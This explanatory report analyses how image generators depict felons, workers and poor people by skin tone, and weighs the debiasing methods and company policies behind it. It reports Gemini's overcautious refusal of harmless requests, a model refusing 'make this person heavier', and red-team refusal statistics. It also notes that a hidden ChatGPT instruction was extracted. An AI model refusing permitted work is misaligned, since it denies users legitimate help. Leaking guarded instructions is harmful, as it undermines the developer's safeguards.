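|---|---|---|
| High-status jobs | 69% type II, under 2% types V–VI | 27% type II, 30% types V–VI |
| Moderate-status jobs | 33% type II, 18% types V–VI | 24% type II, 33% types V–VI |
| Low-status jobs | 24% types I–II, over 48% types V–VI | Type VI down from 34% to 18% |
| Crime | Mostly darker (types IV–VI) | Each type within 2 points of 16.7% |
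| Money and housing | Mostly lighter | Close to equal shares |

The result for crime is closer to the target than the results for jobs, probably because the fallback prompts for crime named skin types directly. The prompts for jobs named racial groups, which the generator had to turn into skin tones. Realistic Vision apparently either followed nearly all the instructions about suspects' skin or made mistakes that cancelled out.

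The light-skinned baseline for poverty is surprising, since most audits of Stable Diffusion found the opposite. The wording may explain it, because "someone struggling financially" could be an office worker with unpaid bills. With that baseline, the same rule made the suspects lighter and the people short of money darker. If a model doesn't tend to draw poor people with dark skin, a rule that adds dark-skinned faces could introduce the association it was meant to remove.

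For the jobs, Nizam and Davis grouped the skin types into light, medium and dark and measured the distance from the target:

error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the share of pictures in group i, and qᵢ is the target share. The error is 0 for a perfect match and 0.67 if the target is equal shares but every face falls into one group. The average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030 in Realistic Vision, from 0.147 to 0.013 in SDXL Turbo, from 0.039 to 0.012 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.029 to 0.007 in DALL-E 2.

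The paper gives a baseline error of 0.179 for high-status jobs in Realistic Vision, but the published percentages in the table above imply at least 0.227. If the percentages are right, the method improved those pictures more than the paper states.

Three older methods did worse on the same jobs. EntiGen, which adds fixed wording to prompts, and ITI-GEN, which learns from reference photographs of each group, both produced a larger average error than no correction did. With EntiGen, 93 percent of the faces for low-status jobs had the two darkest skin types. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions often mention dark skin but seldom light skin, so a request for dark skin has a much stronger effect than a request for light skin. However, requests for light skin seem to have worked in their crime results, which complicates this explanation.

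The third method, Fair Diffusion, steers the denoising process. It reduced the average error to 0.086, but for low-status jobs it raised the error from 0.087 to 0.170. The faces generated for those jobs were already dark, and the correction made them darker. A developer who adjusted a generator to draw more dark-skinned doctors could make its images of felons less representative in the same way.

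The method by Nizam and Davis gives each group a quota, which works only for a set of pictures. If a user asks for one picture of a felon, each of the six groups' shares rounds to zero and the system has to break the tie. Choosing at random would be fair over many users, but each user would still see only one face.

### Hidden instructions in DALL-E

OpenAI took a similar approach without asking users for a target. In July 2022, it added a technique to DALL-E 2 that was meant to make the people in its pictures reflect the world's population. In its own evaluation, OpenAI found that users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

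OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that pictures from an early trial showed mainly white, young women. The company therefore instructed ChatGPT, which expands a user's prompt before DALL-E 3 receives it, to describe more varied people. This raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0 on an internal test of how well the rewritten prompts met OpenAI's guidelines. A second rewriting step could have raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI left that step out to keep the system fast and simple.

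ChatGPT did not show users its instructions, but in December 2023 Derek Leben got it to repeat them. Conitzer and Leben quote a rule to use "all possible different DESCENTS with EQUAL probability". The rule gave Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White as examples. Because the list includes both Caucasian and White, choosing evenly from it would make a third of the people white. It would also include nobody from East Asia. The rule was gone a month later, and OpenAI's reason for removing it is unknown.

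When Baum and Villasenor tested DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024, ChatGPT added the word "diverse" to "a group of rich people" but not to "rich people". Even with the added word, fewer than half of 20 pictures showed a mix of skin tones. ChatGPT did not mention race or gender when it rewrote the prompt "a successful person". If the phrase "a group of" triggered the addition, ChatGPT would not have added "diverse" to "a felon".

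Rewriting prompts also has side effects. OpenAI found that it sometimes added people to scenes that had none. In one of the company's examples, describing a guitarist as Asian also changed the apparent race of the violinist beside him. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a complaint from a user whose storyboard characters changed ethnicity from one picture to the next. A comic about a man leaving prison needs him to look like the same person in every panel. The same newsletter notes that OpenAI's developer interface still rewrites image prompts but now returns the revised text, so developers can see what it added.

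### Google's pause in February 2024

In February 2024, Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching it. TIME reported that users had found it difficult to get pictures of white people and had shared examples of racially diverse Nazis. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

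The prompts "someone walking a dog" and "a German soldier in 1943" both leave out race, but history largely determines the soldier's race. A rule that checks only whether a prompt names a race will treat them alike. In an article excerpted by the AI Incident Database, Sasha Luccioni called the result an overcompensation and said image generators have no notion of time. The problem was not limited to Google. Meta's generator drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, according to Baum and Villasenor.

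The episode is weak evidence against varying the faces for "a felon", because nothing in that prompt indicates the person's race. It is a better argument for checking the context before varying them. "British convicts landing in Australia in 1788" describes a particular group of people, and an equal mix of races would misrepresent them. A rule for the word "convict" would have to distinguish prompts like this from those that leave race open.

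Later results from OpenAI suggest that a generator can be both more varied and more accurate. For its 2025 addendum on GPT-4o, OpenAI tested prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which it expected a particular kind of person. GPT-4o matched the expectation 97 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for DALL-E 3. It also drew more varied people for open prompts such as "a doctor" or "a happy person":

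| Prompts for one person | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI does not report separate results for prompts about crime or poverty. One of its summary measures is easy to satisfy, because a prompt counts as varied if even one of 20 pictures shows a different race from the rest.

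The improvement may not have lasted. Balestri found that 97 percent of the people in pictures from the later GPT Image 1.5 looked white. But Balestri used a different classifier and other prompts, such as "a person", so comparing the two figures can't show whether the model's pictures became less varied.

### Changing the model, or refusing

A developer can also change the model itself. OpenAI said in the GPT-4o addendum that it planned to include more diverse examples in the later stages of training. This could correct the default without rewriting anyone's prompt, but users of a commercial generator can't do it themselves. Nizam and Davis also warn that fine-tuning can lower picture quality or make a model lose other things it has learned.

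Changes to training data can affect people they were not aimed at. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data, and the filter removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. Loosening the filter for DALL-E 3 made the model less biased against drawing women. A developer who removed mugshots to weaken the link between crime and dark skin would need to check who else had become rarer in the data.

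Refusing prompts prevents stereotyped pictures but also blocks legitimate ones. OpenAI measured this tradeoff in GPT-4o using prompts from outside testers who were trying to get around its rules. When the chat model could refuse requests, the share of tests with no prohibited picture rose from 95.5 to 97.1 percent, but the share of permitted requests that went through fell from 94.1 to 85.6 percent. With prompts based on ordinary use, the share of permitted requests that went through fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 percent, so permitted requests were mainly blocked when they were close to the limits of the rules.

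Refusing to depict people can also insult them. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), OpenAI's head of model behaviour wrote that the company's model used to refuse requests like "make this person heavier", which wrongly implied that being heavy was offensive. Refusing to draw "a homeless person" could similarly imply that being homeless is offensive.

### What the companies' current documents cover

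The documents that OpenAI and Google published with their 2026 image models mostly cover prohibited content. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce hateful pictures, and 0.36 percent of the prompts succeeded. That result is little evidence of how the model responds to an ordinary request such as "an inmate". A picture of a dark-skinned inmate doesn't break any rule, even if the model draws every inmate with dark skin.

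Neither the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures on the gender, race or skin tone of the people drawn.

Google's documents are similar. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) prohibit hate speech, such as dehumanising members of protected groups, and describe the models as suited to historically accurate scenes. Both documents report an automatic rating for the variety of styles in non-photographic images, but no measure of the variety of people. Both companies may test this internally, but without published results, outsiders can't tell whether a new version draws felons or homeless people differently from the last one.

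### Which faces should "a felon" produce?

Conitzer and Leben compare several possible targets for pictures of doctors. The table applies the same rules to felons, with prisoners standing in for them:

| Rule | Black doctors per 100 | Black felons per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for five census races | 20 | 20 |
| Share of the US population | 14 | 14 |
| Share of the real group | 6 | 33 |

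Matching a group's real demographics produces the fewest Black faces in images of doctors and the most in images of felons. A developer who matches real demographics for one group but depicts races equally for the other needs a reason for the difference.

One option is to make images of felons match the demographics of the prison population. Nizam and Davis reject arrest records as a target because they reflect policing patterns, but their system accepts employment statistics for doctors, which also reflect unequal opportunities. A stronger reason for treating the two differently is that showing more Black felons can add to suspicion of Black people, which showing more Black doctors can't do.

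Matching generated felons to prison statistics is also difficult in practice, because the statistics record race and the generator has to turn race into skin tone. In one stress test, Nizam and Davis set a target of 80 percent Black people for high-status jobs. Of the 50 faces, 43 had the darkest skin type and none had either of the two next-darkest types. Felons generated from prison statistics could therefore match the racial mix of real prisoners but have much darker skin.

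One possible target is to match the general population, but this hides racial disparities in imprisonment, and someone has to decide which population to use. OpenAI chose the world's population for DALL-E 2 and later said it hoped to adapt defaults to each user's location. With location-based defaults, a user in Finland who asked for "a felon" might get images that match Finland's demographics, even though "felon" is mainly an American legal term. Applied consistently, matching the general population would also make half of the felons depicted women, although women are only about 7 percent of sentenced prisoners.

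One approach is to show all skin tones equally often. No real group has this mix, and the result depends on the scale, since equal shares of Fitzpatrick's six types would produce a different set of faces than equal shares of Monk's ten steps. The advantage is that nobody has to decide which crime statistics to trust. If 83 percent of generated inmates have darker skin, as in Bloomberg's test, a set of four pictures will show only darker-skinned people 47 percent of the time. With equal shares of the Fitzpatrick types, this falls to 6 percent.

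Depicting equal numbers of felons with lighter and darker skin would weaken the association between crime and dark skin only if generators also balanced skin tones for other prompts. If half of the felons in generated images had darker skin but nearly all the doctors still had light skin, viewers would see much the same contrast as before.

One approach is to ask users who should be depicted, since only they know whether the pictures are for a report on prisons or a crime novel. But users can also ask for the stereotype, and Nizam and Davis acknowledge that people could use their system to exclude groups. They leave the question of how people would set targets for who is depicted to future work. Many users would probably accept the default, which the developer would still have to choose.

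An image generator can leave out the face and show a cell door or a court file, which can illustrate an article about felons without suggesting what felons look like. This fits the view of Bianchi and colleagues that there is no right face for such a prompt. However, the user doesn't get the person they asked for, and if generators showed the faces of doctors but never those of felons, the pictures could make felons seem less human.

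For a single picture with no context, the best default is probably to choose the skin tone at random from the same mix for every role, since this avoids implying anything about who commits crimes. Matching prison statistics is appropriate only for sets of pictures meant to show who is in prison.

### Expression, clothes and gender

None of these targets for skin tone would change the rest of the picture. If a prompt for "a person with a criminal record" specifies light skin, the model still generates an expression and clothes to match the words "criminal record". In Datta and colleagues' experiment, mentioning a criminal record changed the pictures enough for a classifier to detect the difference, even when the prompts named the same race.

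The error measure that Nizam and Davis use would not detect this. A set of 50 images of scowling men in torn coats would get a nearly perfect score as long as eight or nine of the men had each skin type. The measure would also miss the shortage of women. Only about 4 percent of the homeless people in SDXL's images were women, or two in a set of 50, and a skin-tone target would not raise that number.

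The system can also take a target for gender. Nizam and Davis show examples for librarians, social workers and "a friendly person", which had all produced mostly women, but they show none for crime or homelessness. Quotas soon become impractical as more traits are added. Six skin types, two genders, three age groups and three expressions make 108 combinations, more than twice the number of pictures in each of their sets. Drawing each trait at random for every picture would avoid this problem, but it would ignore real connections between traits, such as the larger share of women among homeless people in families.

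Changing the skin tone could also unintentionally change other things. If "light skin" gave a suspect a clean shirt and a mild expression, a set of images could have equal numbers of each skin type and still make the darker-skinned suspects look more threatening. Nizam and Davis say they did not test for this. A researcher could test for it by generating the same suspect from the same starting noise with each of the six skin types, then asking people to rate how angry and how well dressed each one looks.
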